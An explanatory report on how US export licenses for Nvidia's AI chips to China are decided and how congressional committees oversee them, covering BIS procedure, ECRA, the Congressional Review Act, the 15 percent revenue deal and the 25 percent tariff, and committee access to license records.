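# Congressional oversight of AI chip export licensing decisions

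## Who decides whether an AI chip may be sold to China, and which committees watch?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the processors on which companies train and run AI systems, partly out of concern that they would help China's armed forces. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip there needs an export license, which is government permission for a stated quantity to go to a stated buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, issues these licenses. It also writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on which items need a license for which destinations and users. Its authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), a 2018 law on "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses.

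Congress has no vote on individual licenses under that law, but its committees can ask for records, question officials, request audits and write new legislation. In 2025 and 2026, members of both parties used these tools over the H20 and the more powerful H200, two chips made by the American company Nvidia. Congress and the executive branch have struggled for decades with the underlying problem of balancing national security against the competitiveness of American exporters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

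### From application to license

Suppose Nvidia applies to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company. Several such companies had each obtained about that many by November 2026, according to the Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) registers the application, officials have 90 days to settle it or send it to the President. That limit is set by BIS's *Part 750* (as it stood on March 1, 2026), the part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) on license processing.

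BIS staff first spend up to nine days checking that the exporter has classified the chip correctly and supplied the right documents. They then decide the case themselves or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application, though each can waive its review of the types of application that don't concern it. Defense concentrates on items controlled for national security and "regional stability", which is the heading that covers the AI chip rules. Energy focuses mainly on nuclear proliferation, and State is interested in most categories. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. A department that recommends denial must cite its legal grounds, and one that misses the deadline is treated as having no objection.

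If the departments disagree, the case climbs a ladder of committees:

| Stage | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| First check | BIS staff | 9 days |
| Department review | Defense, State and Energy each send a recommendation | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | The chair, a Commerce official | 14 days, then 5 to appeal |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
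| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote, with the Commerce Secretary in the chair | 11 days, then 5 to appeal |
| President | The President | None stated |

The steps before the President add up to 90 days, but a case can take much longer because the clock stops while the exporter answers questions or negotiates conditions, while officials check the buyer, and while a foreign government considers giving assurances about how the buyer will use the goods. An Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press that review and licensing of its H200 sales had "spanned more than half a year", according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* describes a more hurried process, though the two accounts may both be true. Three people with knowledge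 of the matter told the outlet that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

Commerce's role in resolving licensing disputes has drawn complaints for years. The chair of the Operating Committee hears the other departments and then decides alone, while Commerce also sits as a member. *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs*, a commentary on the House Foreign Affairs Committee's findings, says the committee argued that this arrangement let Commerce override other agencies too often. By contrast, *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, by the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, warned that an amendment offered during House work on the fiscal year 2022 defense bill would have let any one agency's view dominate. Under the existing procedure, a department that loses at the Operating Committee has five days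 to appeal, and an official in a Senate-confirmed post must sign the appeal. At the next level, only the head of the department can sign. A dispute over a single chip order therefore reaches cabinet level only when a department's leaders think it is worth appealing, or when the Commerce Secretary calls the meeting.

Congress put very little of the licensing process into statute. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires the Commerce Secretary to set up a licensing procedure in which "appropriate" federal agencies take part. The procedure must provide for denying any export that would significantly harm the American defense industrial base. The steps for escalating disputes between agencies have only the support of a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that export controls should follow Executive Order 12981, the 1995 order on which the procedure rests. A later president could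 change those steps by issuing another order.

If BIS intends to deny Nvidia's application, it must tell the company within five days of the decision, give reasons so far as security allows, and name any changes that might allow approval. The company has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the denial becomes final on the 45th day, and the company then has another 45 days to appeal within the department. If BIS approves, the license covers the chips, buyer and use described in the application, subject to any conditions the departments attached. Officials at the reviewing departments told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that BIS had sometimes removed agreed conditions without consulting them. BIS replied, in GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), that those conditions were redundant or clashed with standard terms. BIS can also revoke any license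 without notice, and a license obtained with a false statement is void from the start.

Committees get no warning before BIS licenses a sale of AI chips to a Chinese buyer. Part 750 requires the Secretaries of Commerce and State to give committees 30 days' notice before licensing militarily significant goods, but only for countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism. The regulation lists Iran, North Korea and Syria. A 2025 amendment to ECRA does require Commerce to report to committees each year, after the fact, on applications to supply Chinese and other organizations on two of its restricted-party lists. The report covers the applicant, the item, the end user, the estimated value and the decision, according to the text of the law on CustomsMobile. Lawmakers have to ask about Chinese buyers on neither list.

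### Rules and licenses

A license permits one exporter to make one set of sales, while a rule changes the terms for every exporter. Most of the arguments of 2026 stem from one rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Before it, BIS reviewed applications to send H200s to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning it rejected them unless the applicant could show why it should approve them. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed them case by case. It issued the change as a final rule with immediate effect, without first inviting public comment, because ECRA exempts export rules from the usual procedure.

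The new standard applies to chips with a "total processing performance," a measure of raw computing speed, below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X fall under both limits. To qualify, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to customers for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

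The rule did not itself approve any exports. BIS expected it to bring in about 100 more license applications a year, and the departments still had to review each one. An approved license allows a sale but does not require one. On July 14, 2026, six months after the rule, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then BIS had approved licenses for more than 879,000 chips.

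BIS also maintains the Entity List, which names foreign organizations to which exports need a special license. In November 2026, a dispute over the list became public. It concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and Nvidia customer that US authorities were investigating for possibly diverting chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department, State and Defense had favored restricting Megaspeed for months while Commerce did not act, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Cabinet members rarely describe each other's hesitation in public, and committees gained a lead they would not have gotten from the licensing procedure itself.

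### The decisions that Congress contested

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 in China, which halted sales. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay within the earlier export limits. Three months later the administration assured Nvidia that shipments could resume, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chip sales to China, though the legality of that arrangement is disputed. BIS published no rule for any of these decisions, so Congress had little written record to examine.

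On December 8, 2025, after meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee, the legal news site JD Supra reported. The announcement was neither a rule nor a license, so exporters had to wait for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to act. BIS issued its rule on January 13, 2026, and published it two days later. Kessler argued in the BIS announcement that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

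The fee became an import tariff. The chipmaker TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the January rule relaxed the standard only for exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). An H200 bound for China therefore has to go from Taiwan to the United States first. The laboratory tests it there, and the government collects 25 percent on its arrival under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the President restrict imports that threaten national security. In a November 2026 letter on the Senate Finance Committee's website (2026), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Richard Neal called the result an apparent export tax in disguise.

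The January rule was still in force on December 5, 2026. Sales to China of chips above either ceiling still face a presumption of denial, as do sales of H200-class chips to the foreign branches of companies headquartered there. On November 16, 2026, BIS announced a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent computing power from data centers abroad. Exporters will need a license to send advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to companies in restricted countries, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The new rule takes effect 90 days after its announcement, around the middle of February 2027. Four days after the announcement, Bessent told CNBC that "the remote access has been curtailed" and that no further limits on older chips were necessary.

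Trade under the January rule has stopped, and on the available evidence Congress had little to do with it. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, and that it was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. Beijing had by then restricted H200 imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong. The licenses remain, so shipments could resume without a new decision in Washington unless BIS revokes the licenses or they expire.

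### The committees

A "committee of jurisdiction" is one whose assigned subjects include export controls. The two most important are House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, and a bill to change ECRA would normally start in one of them. Other committees have narrower jurisdiction over export controls.

| Committee | What it can do about chip licenses | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| House Foreign Affairs | Draft and report export control bills, question BIS officials, request license records | A bill still has to pass both chambers and survive a possible veto |
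| Senate Banking | The same in the Senate, and vet the President's nominee to run BIS | The same |
| House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Investigate, publish findings, recommend legislation | Cannot report bills to the House |
| House and Senate Intelligence | Obtain classified assessments of Chinese buyers and middlemen | Do not write export control law; much of what they learn stays secret |
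| House and Senate Appropriations | Set BIS's annual budget and attach conditions to it | Work through yearly spending bills, which are a slow way to reach one license |

Committees' roles overlap when a case is big enough. In early November 2026, newspapers reported that US officials believed an executive at Megaspeed had spied for China, and that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang had had an affair with her. Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned as chief executive on November 12. The chairs of House Foreign Affairs, the Select Committee and House Intelligence (Brian Mast, John Moolenaar and Rick Crawford, all Republicans) jointly wrote to Huang. Each committee had something the others lacked. Foreign Affairs has authority over the licensing law, Intelligence has access to the underlying reports, and the Select Committee has staff who work on China full time. Huang and Nvidia's general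 counsel, Tim Teter, agreed to transcribed interviews with all three committees, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026).

The tariff arrangement brought in two more committees, Senate Finance and House Ways and Means, which handle taxes and trade and ordinarily have no say over chip licenses. Because the administration chose to collect its 25 percent as an import duty, Wyden and Neal, the senior Democrats on those committees, could claim jurisdiction over the whole transaction.

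### Chairs and ranking members

The majority party in each chamber chairs every standing committee, and the senior minority member of each committee is its ranking member. A chair decides which hearings the committee holds and which bills it takes up, and House rules allow a committee to delegate its subpoena power to the chair. A ranking member cannot force anyone to appear, but can write letters, ask for records and briefings, question witnesses at hearings and, in the House, insist on a day of testimony from witnesses the minority chooses.

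On November 12, 2026, after the Huang reports, Wyden and Neal announced an investigation and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to preserve all records on Nvidia's licenses and on the tariff. They reminded him that destroying records to obstruct a congressional investigation is a crime. They did not demand the records, and could not compel him to produce them without votes from the majority. The same day Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chair of Senate Banking, invited Lutnick to testify on December 10, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. Lutnick agreed, then withdrew. Scott called the refusal "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel him to testify. By the evening of December 1 a White House official was promising that Lutnick would agree to a rescheduled hearing, according to *US Commerce Secy Howard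 Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). Scott's party may have mattered as much as his position as chair, since an administration can ignore a threat from the opposition more easily than one from its own side.

On November 19, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released details of Nvidia's and AMD's applications for licenses to sell AI chips to China, citing his authority under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) called this the most detailed public disclosure in the law's history. Mast had also introduced a bill in December 2025 that would require notice to Congress before such chips are sold to adversaries, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025). Any member can introduce a bill, but as chairman Mast could also put his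 on the committee's agenda.

A GAO audit can continue after the party that requested it loses its majority. GAO started its review of BIS licensing in February 2024 at the request of Charles Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader in the Senate. When it reported to him in June 2025, he was minority leader. Commerce, by then under a Republican president, accepted all four recommendations.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. Gregory Meeks is in line to chair the Foreign Affairs Committee and Jim Himes the Intelligence Committee. In November, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries named them as leading the party's inquiries into the Nvidia affair. As chairs, they would control hearing schedules and, subject to the rules their committees adopt, subpoenas. House subpoenas and House bills that have not become law expire with the old Congress, and the Select Committee exists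 only because each new House has voted to renew it.

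## What power did Congress give away in the Export Control Reform Act, and what did it keep?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade and to set taxes and duties, so a president who wants to restrict or permit chip sales to China relies mostly on powers that Congress has delegated by statute. In the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), Congress delegated almost all of its power over export controls and kept little beyond a right to information. It could not delegate a power to tax exports, because the Constitution forbids such taxes. That ban now matters because the government takes 25 percent on H200 chips bound for China.

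### What the President and the Commerce Secretary received

The main grants of authority are in five consecutive sections of title 50 of the U.S. Code.

| Section | Who acts | Power or duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4811 | The President | Policy goals for export controls |
| 4812 | The President | Must control exports in order to carry out those goals |
| 4813 | The Commerce Secretary, consulting State, Defense and Energy | Lists controlled items and dangerous buyers; requires, conditions, suspends and revokes licenses; makes exceptions |
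| 4814 | The President | Relies on Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and the intelligence director for advice and review |
| 4815 | The Commerce Secretary | Sets up the licensing procedure, with no fee for applicants |

Much of this language is mandatory, such as the instruction that the President "shall control" exports. But Congress let the executive branch decide how strictly to control an AI chip, and the policy goals don't settle the question because they can conflict. One is to restrict exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. Section 4812 also requires the President to maintain American leadership in science and engineering and to strengthen the country's industrial base. Opponents of H200 sales can cite the first goal and supporters the other two. According to Lawfare, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, argued that it was better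 for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. On this view, strict controls had mainly helped Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Section 4812 also requires the President to protect American technology by prohibiting "unauthorized" transfers, particularly to threatening countries, but licensed sales are authorized.

Congress wrote firmer limits for some exports. The Secretary of Commerce must deny an application if the activity would contribute materially to a nuclear explosive device, a missile, or a chemical or biological weapon. The Act has no equivalent rule for AI chips. The closest rule requires Commerce to refuse exports that would significantly harm the defense industrial base. But all three of section 4815's definitions of that harm concern goods produced in the United States or the workers who produce them. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so this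 rule would be hard to use to stop an H200 sale.

### Public comment and the courts

Most federal agencies work under the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that requires them to publish proposed rules and consider the public's comments. It also lets people harmed by an agency's decision challenge it in court, where judges can strike it down if it is arbitrary or badly reasoned. Section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code exempts export control decisions from both the comment requirement and this kind of court review, with narrow exceptions.

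The exemption covers both rules and licenses. If a company thinks BIS ignored the evidence when it licensed 10,000 H200s for a Chinese buyer, it cannot use the Administrative Procedure Act to have a judge examine the reasoning. A company whose own application BIS has refused cannot use the act that way either.

A plaintiff can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or did something ECRA plainly does not allow. The second argument is hard to win, because judges are usually more forgiving when deciding whether an official had any power to act than when deciding whether the official used that power sensibly. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a request to suspend the listing of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that said Commerce had exceeded its authority by putting it on the Entity List.

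### What Congress kept

Section 4821(c) requires the President to notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance of any proposed amendment to the Export Administration Regulations and to explain its purpose. The section sets no minimum notice period, so notice the day before would arguably satisfy it. It gives the committees no power to delay the amendment and sets no penalty for failing to notify them.

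The duty to give advance notice under section 4821(c) also covers only amendments to the regulations. Section 4813 lets the Commerce Secretary impose a license requirement by writing to an individual company, without amending the regulations. The administration dealt directly with Nvidia over the H20 in April and July 2025, so neither decision required advance notice.

Congress also kept the right to receive reports, including the yearly report on applications to supply organizations on two restricted-party lists, and committees can request license records. Lawmakers learn from these what BIS has already done. ECRA does not require BIS to notify Congress before issuing a chip license for China or to wait while Congress considers it, and it gives Congress no vote on the license.

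Congress wrote a stronger requirement into the same law, the 30-day notice for licenses to countries on the terrorism list. The State Department must describe in that notice what the goods can do, why the buyer wants them and how it means to use them. It must also explain why the sale serves the national interest and analyze the effect on the buyer's armed forces, the regional military balance and American relations with neighboring countries. Members have been asking most of these questions about the H200. But China is not on the terrorism list, and even for countries that are, this part of ECRA provides for notice but not a vote.

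The effect was visible in the spring of 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs, read the first H200 license after BIS had issued it. In March they warned that the license showed the risks of such sales, but disclosure restrictions kept them from giving details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia's H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). On May 5, Senator Chris Coons was still asking Lutnick how many H200s the department had licensed and how many had reached China, two weeks after asking him about shipments at a hearing, according to a letter released by the Office of Sen. Coons (2026).

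### Can Congress use the Congressional Review Act?

Congress can always overturn a BIS decision by passing a new law. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives it a faster way to cancel a regulation. An agency must submit each new rule to both chambers and to GAO before it takes effect. For a limited period, usually described as 60 days, Congress can use special procedures to pass a joint resolution of disapproval. GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act* explains that if the resolution becomes law, the rule has no force, and the agency cannot issue a substantially similar one unless Congress later authorizes it. The President can veto the resolution, so Congress would normally need two-thirds of each chamber to cancel a rule that the sitting president supports.

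The Congressional Review Act fairly clearly covers BIS rules. Section 4821(a) lists the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act that do not apply to export controls, and the review law is not among them. A government lawyer could counter that the review law borrows its definition of a "rule" from one of the exempted sections. Lawmakers from both parties have used it against BIS anyway. In July 2024 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 24 to 23 for a Republican resolution against a Biden administration rule on firearms exports, Washington Tariff & Trade Letter reported.

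Democrats tried the same thing in 2026. BIS had suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to the affiliates of certain listed companies. On March 5, Warren and ten colleagues introduced a Senate resolution to cancel the suspension, *S.J. Res. 112* (2026). It went to the Banking Committee, which Republicans control. The review law lets 30 senators petition to remove such a resolution from committee, and a petition moved this one to the Senate calendar on April 30. A minority that cannot set a committee's agenda can therefore force a vote and put every senator on record, but it still needs a majority to win. The same week, the Senate refused, by 47 to 50, to take up a resolution against an immigration rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Blocks Bid to Revive Automatic Work Permit Extensions* (2026). The review law provides no equivalent petition in the House,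 so House leaders can leave a resolution without a vote.

If BIS submitted the January 2026 rule on H200s to Congress at about the time of publication, the Senate's fast-track period for cancelling it ran out months ago. Cancellation would only have restored the presumption of denial, and BIS could still have approved applications.

An agency's action can fall under the review law even if the agency doesn't call it a rule. In May 2025 BIS announced in a press release that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation requiring licenses for advanced chips and for the numerical parameters, or "weights", of the most advanced AI models. Warren asked GAO whether the announcement counted as a rule. Commerce argued that it was a first step toward a formal repeal and only described how officials would use their discretion. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau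 of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that the instruction not to enforce was final, applied to every exporter, and lifted obligations that the regulation had imposed, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. GAO did not treat the planned repeal as a rule, because Commerce had not yet taken the steps needed to carry it out.

When GAO decides that an action never submitted to Congress is a rule, the Senate starts the review period on the day GAO's opinion appears in the Congressional Record, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. Warren had the opinion on this action printed there on May 18, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). A resolution would still have needed either the signature of the president, whose own officials had made the announcement, or enough votes to override his veto.

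### Can Congress use it against a single license?

The Congressional Review Act probably does not cover individual chip licenses. It excludes rules "of particular applicability", which GAO describes as rules addressed to an identified entity and based on its specific circumstances. A license for Nvidia to sell a stated number of chips to a stated buyer fits that description closely. The license may not be a rule at all, since the Administrative Procedure Act classes licensing decisions as "orders".

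A Senate majority can get around this kind of objection, as it did in 2025 in a fight over California's car emissions standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had granted California waivers to set stricter standards than the rest of the country. GAO concluded that the waivers were orders, which the review law doesn't cover, according to a senator's account in the Congressional Record (2025). Republicans went ahead anyway. On May 21, 2025, the Senate upheld a ruling that widened access to the fast track, according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service. The next day it voted 51 to 44 to cancel the waiver that allowed California to phase out new gasoline cars, Roll Call (2025) reported.

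This precedent has limited use against chip licenses. The Biden administration had issued the waivers, and the Trump administration's EPA then submitted them to Congress as rules so that Congress could cancel them. The President wanted the resolutions to pass. An administration that issued an H200 license would have no reason to submit it to Congress, and GAO would be unlikely to call the license a rule. A future president and a friendly Congress might use the California method to cancel a predecessor's licenses, but that president could simply have BIS revoke them.

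### Could members of Congress or a competitor sue?

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means showing a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. Disagreeing with a decision is not enough, even for a legislator. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by six members of Congress to a law that let the President cancel individual spending items. The members said the law had weakened their votes. The Court reasoned that this loss of political power was too abstract, that all members shared it equally, and that neither chamber had authorized the suit.

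Warren or Meeks would face the same difficulty in challenging an H200 license. Their case would be weaker in one respect, because ECRA gives members no licensing vote for BIS to take away. A court would be more likely to hear a suit authorized by the full House or Senate, but authorization would need a majority, and a majority that disliked a license could also pursue legislation.

A private company could more easily show an injury. If an American cloud provider lost its place in the queue for H200s because Nvidia had sold them to a Chinese competitor, it would have the kind of financial loss that courts recognize. The loss would be hard to prove, though, because the January rule requires Nvidia to certify that its China sales do not delay American orders, and the court would want evidence that blocking the license would have gotten the provider its chips sooner. A rival chipmaker could instead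 argue that the government had kept it out of a market while letting a competitor in.

Even with standing, either company would face section 4821(a), which rules out claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. It would have to claim instead that the license violated the Constitution or went plainly beyond ECRA. For most licenses no such claim is available, because ECRA gives the Secretary so much discretion. The charge on chip sales is different because Congress and the Constitution both explicitly limit such charges.

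### The 15 percent deal and the ban on fees

Under section 4815(c), "no fee may be charged in connection with" submitting, processing or considering a license application. The August 2025 deal for 15 percent of revenue covered sales to China of the H20 and AMD's comparable chip, the MI308. Newsday described the payments as part of a deal to secure licenses and reported that President Trump said he had first wanted 20 percent.

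Former export control officials pointed to the fee ban almost immediately. One BIS official noted that the licenses did not mention the payments as a condition, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. The administration could therefore argue that, on a narrow reading, a company that promises money separately has not paid to have its application considered. But the ban's phrase "in connection with" is broad, and it would be odd if the government could avoid the ban by leaving the payment out of the license. Six Democratic senators, including Warren and Schumer, wrote that the deal violated the purpose of export control law, according to The Hill's *Senate Democrats urge Trump to walk back Nvidia, AMD deal*. House members argued in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025) that it also broke the constitutional ban on export taxes.

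In early December 2026, Meeks said that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had considered the government's share of H20 sales illegal and that Nvidia had used a workaround for the H200, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026). Palmer's *Trump Hit With Explosive Claim After Secret Testimony* (2026) quotes Meeks as telling the broadcaster MS NOW, "They were trying to do something illegal." Meeks's account is one side's description of what a witness thought, and a company lawyer's opinion does not bind a court. If accurate, it would at least show that the legal problem had been apparent to the people making the deal.

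### Why the 25 percent became a tariff

For the H200, the administration replaced the direct payment with an import tariff. On January 14, 2026, the day after BIS released its new licensing rule, Trump used Section 232 to impose a 25 percent tariff on a narrow category of advanced chips, including H200s that arrive from Taiwan for testing on their way to China. If the customs value matched the sale price, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of China sales in the quarter that ended October 25 would have raised about $600 million for the government.

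*BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggested that the tariff might be a way to collect the money without breaking the fee ban. Whether it succeeds depends on three legal questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examined them in March but gave no firm answer to any.

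**Is it a proper Section 232 tariff?** Section 232 lets the President "adjust the imports" of a product after the Commerce Secretary finds that they threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that this power includes charging fees. In February 2026, the Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under a different law, but observed that Section 232 does authorize duties. The administration can also rely on the Commerce Secretary's finding, reported in the tariff proclamation, that American factories make too few chips to meet the country's needs, which leaves the country dependent on foreign suppliers.

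This tariff seems badly designed to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, startups, research, consumer products and the public sector, among other uses. These exemptions cover most of the imports that would make the country dependent. The remaining chips are largely ones that enter the United States for testing and then leave. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the government may be "adjusting imports to impose tariffs". Supporters can reply that the tariff might still apply to some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its China-bound chips in the United States.

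The timing also looks awkward, because Trump announced the 25 percent charge on December 8, 2025, two weeks before the Commerce Secretary reportedly sent him the findings on which the tariff depends. Wyden and Neal give the December 22 date for the findings in their November 2026 letter on the Senate Finance Committee website. They mainly object that Trump used Section 232, which Congress wrote to protect the country from dangerous imports, to profit from exports that they consider dangerous.

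Congress did not limit the fee ban to charges that BIS collects under ECRA, so a tariff under another statute could still be a fee "in connection with" a license application. The timing supports that reading, as does the way the tariff and the licensing rule fit together. However, importers owe the duty whether or not BIS later approves an export, and the duty would not apply to chips made in the United States and sold to China. No court appears to have interpreted the ban.

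The ban is also meant to keep the government from having a financial interest in approving licenses. In a January 2026 letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo, House members warned that the 25 percent charge created an incentive to approve more chips than national security would justify.

**Is the 15 percent deal a tax on exports?** The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court has applied it strictly, striking down taxes on shipping documents for exported goods and on insurance for export shipments because they were so closely tied to exporting. In 1998 it rejected what Congress had called a "user fee" on cargo leaving American ports. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* compared that case with the 15 percent deal. The clause allows general taxes that also fall on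 exporters, such as a tax on all corporate income.

The administration's best answer is that it charges the 25 percent on imports, which the clause does not mention. That may be enough if a court looks at the form of the tax, but less so if it looks at the effect, because the chips enter the country only because BIS requires it, and nearly everyone importing them for use in the United States is exempt. The government could also defend the charge as payment for a service, such as the security review. It does not appear to have done so, and a charge set at a percentage of the chips' value is hard to present as the cost of testing them.

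On the available arguments, the original 15 percent deal looks harder to defend than the tariff, because the companies agreed to pay directly out of their China revenue. The government can cite a statute for the tariff, but the exemptions make it look very much like a charge for permission to export. A court willing to consider how the tariff works, rather than what it is called, would have good reasons to reject it.

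### Who could bring the case

Ordinary tariffs attract many plaintiffs. In August 2026, 25 states asked the Court of International Trade to strike down a set of broad tariffs and order refunds, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026). Those tariffs raised prices across the economy, but the chip tariff exempts public agencies and most other American buyers, so very few people in the United States have paid it.

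Nvidia and AMD are the obvious plaintiffs, but winning could hurt them. If a court ruled that the government could not take its 25 percent, BIS could start refusing the licenses, and the companies would lose the sales. Since Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026, a claim for a refund of past duties would put fewer sales at risk, which may make suing slightly more attractive. But Nvidia still needs BIS's approval for other exports, so it has little reason to sue the department that grants it.

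Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware in January 2026 for access to its records, arguing that ECRA prohibits the payments. They did not sue the government, so even a complete victory would leave the tariff in place.

The Congressional Research Service concluded that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the President can make such arrangements. Congress could amend ECRA to state that a tariff tied to a license counts as a fee, or amend Section 232 to exclude goods imported only to be re-exported. It could also try to approve the arrangement by statute, but that would not help if the charge is an export tax, because the Export Clause binds Congress too.

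## Can committees see license records, and can they publish them?

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) gives the senior minority members of certain committees access to license records, which is why Warren and Meeks could read the first H200 license in early 2026. They could not tell the public what it said because the same subsection limits what committees may disclose. A full committee can lift that limit, but the law requires its members to vote first. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on almost 880,000 chips that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved for Chinese buyers, though it is unclear whether the members had voted.

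### The rules on access and disclosure

Subsection (h) of the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement* requires Commerce to withhold from the public information it obtains through license applications, investigations and other export control work. The rule covers the application, the license and the decision. Journalists and competitors cannot get these records under the Freedom of Information Act, the general law on public access to federal documents. The Commerce Secretary may release them after determining that doing so is in the national interest.

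Exporters have their own reasons to want this secrecy. Nvidia's license applications show who its customers are and how many chips each one wants, which would be useful to a competitor such as AMD.

The subsection states that nothing in the section authorizes withholding information from Congress or from GAO, whose auditors work with the same records. The wording goes back to 1975, when Commerce Secretary Rogers Morton refused to give a House subcommittee the reports that companies had filed about the Arab boycott of Israel. He argued that the confidentiality clause in the export law then in force applied to Congress too. Morton handed over the reports after the subcommittee voted to hold him in contempt, and Congress later amended the law to rule out his argument. An administration can still try to refuse on other grounds, such as executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep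 some internal deliberations confidential.

The subsection then requires Commerce to make information available to any committee or subcommittee "of appropriate jurisdiction" when its chair or ranking member asks. Neither needs a vote or a subpoena to make the request, which is an unusual power for a ranking member. The requirement also covers records that Commerce obtained under the Export Administration Act of 1979, the law that ECRA replaced.

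House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking clearly qualify. ECRA does not define "appropriate jurisdiction", so the chair of the Select Committee would have a weaker claim, as would Wyden and Neal on the tax and trade committees. An individual senator has no claim under this provision, so when Senator Coons asked Lutnick on May 5, 2026, how many H200s the department had licensed, he depended on Lutnick's goodwill. A BIS table dated May 11 contained the answer, and the public saw it in November.

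BIS could also read the right narrowly, because it covers information "obtained" under ECRA or the Export Administration Regulations. BIS has plainly obtained a license application, but the word less clearly covers a memo in which Kessler explains a decision to his staff. Committees can reply that the secrecy rule treats license decisions as information "submitted or obtained", so the access rule should treat them the same way. This argument is good for decisions, and probably for other departments' recommendations, but weak for a White House conversation about whether to allow H200 sales at all.

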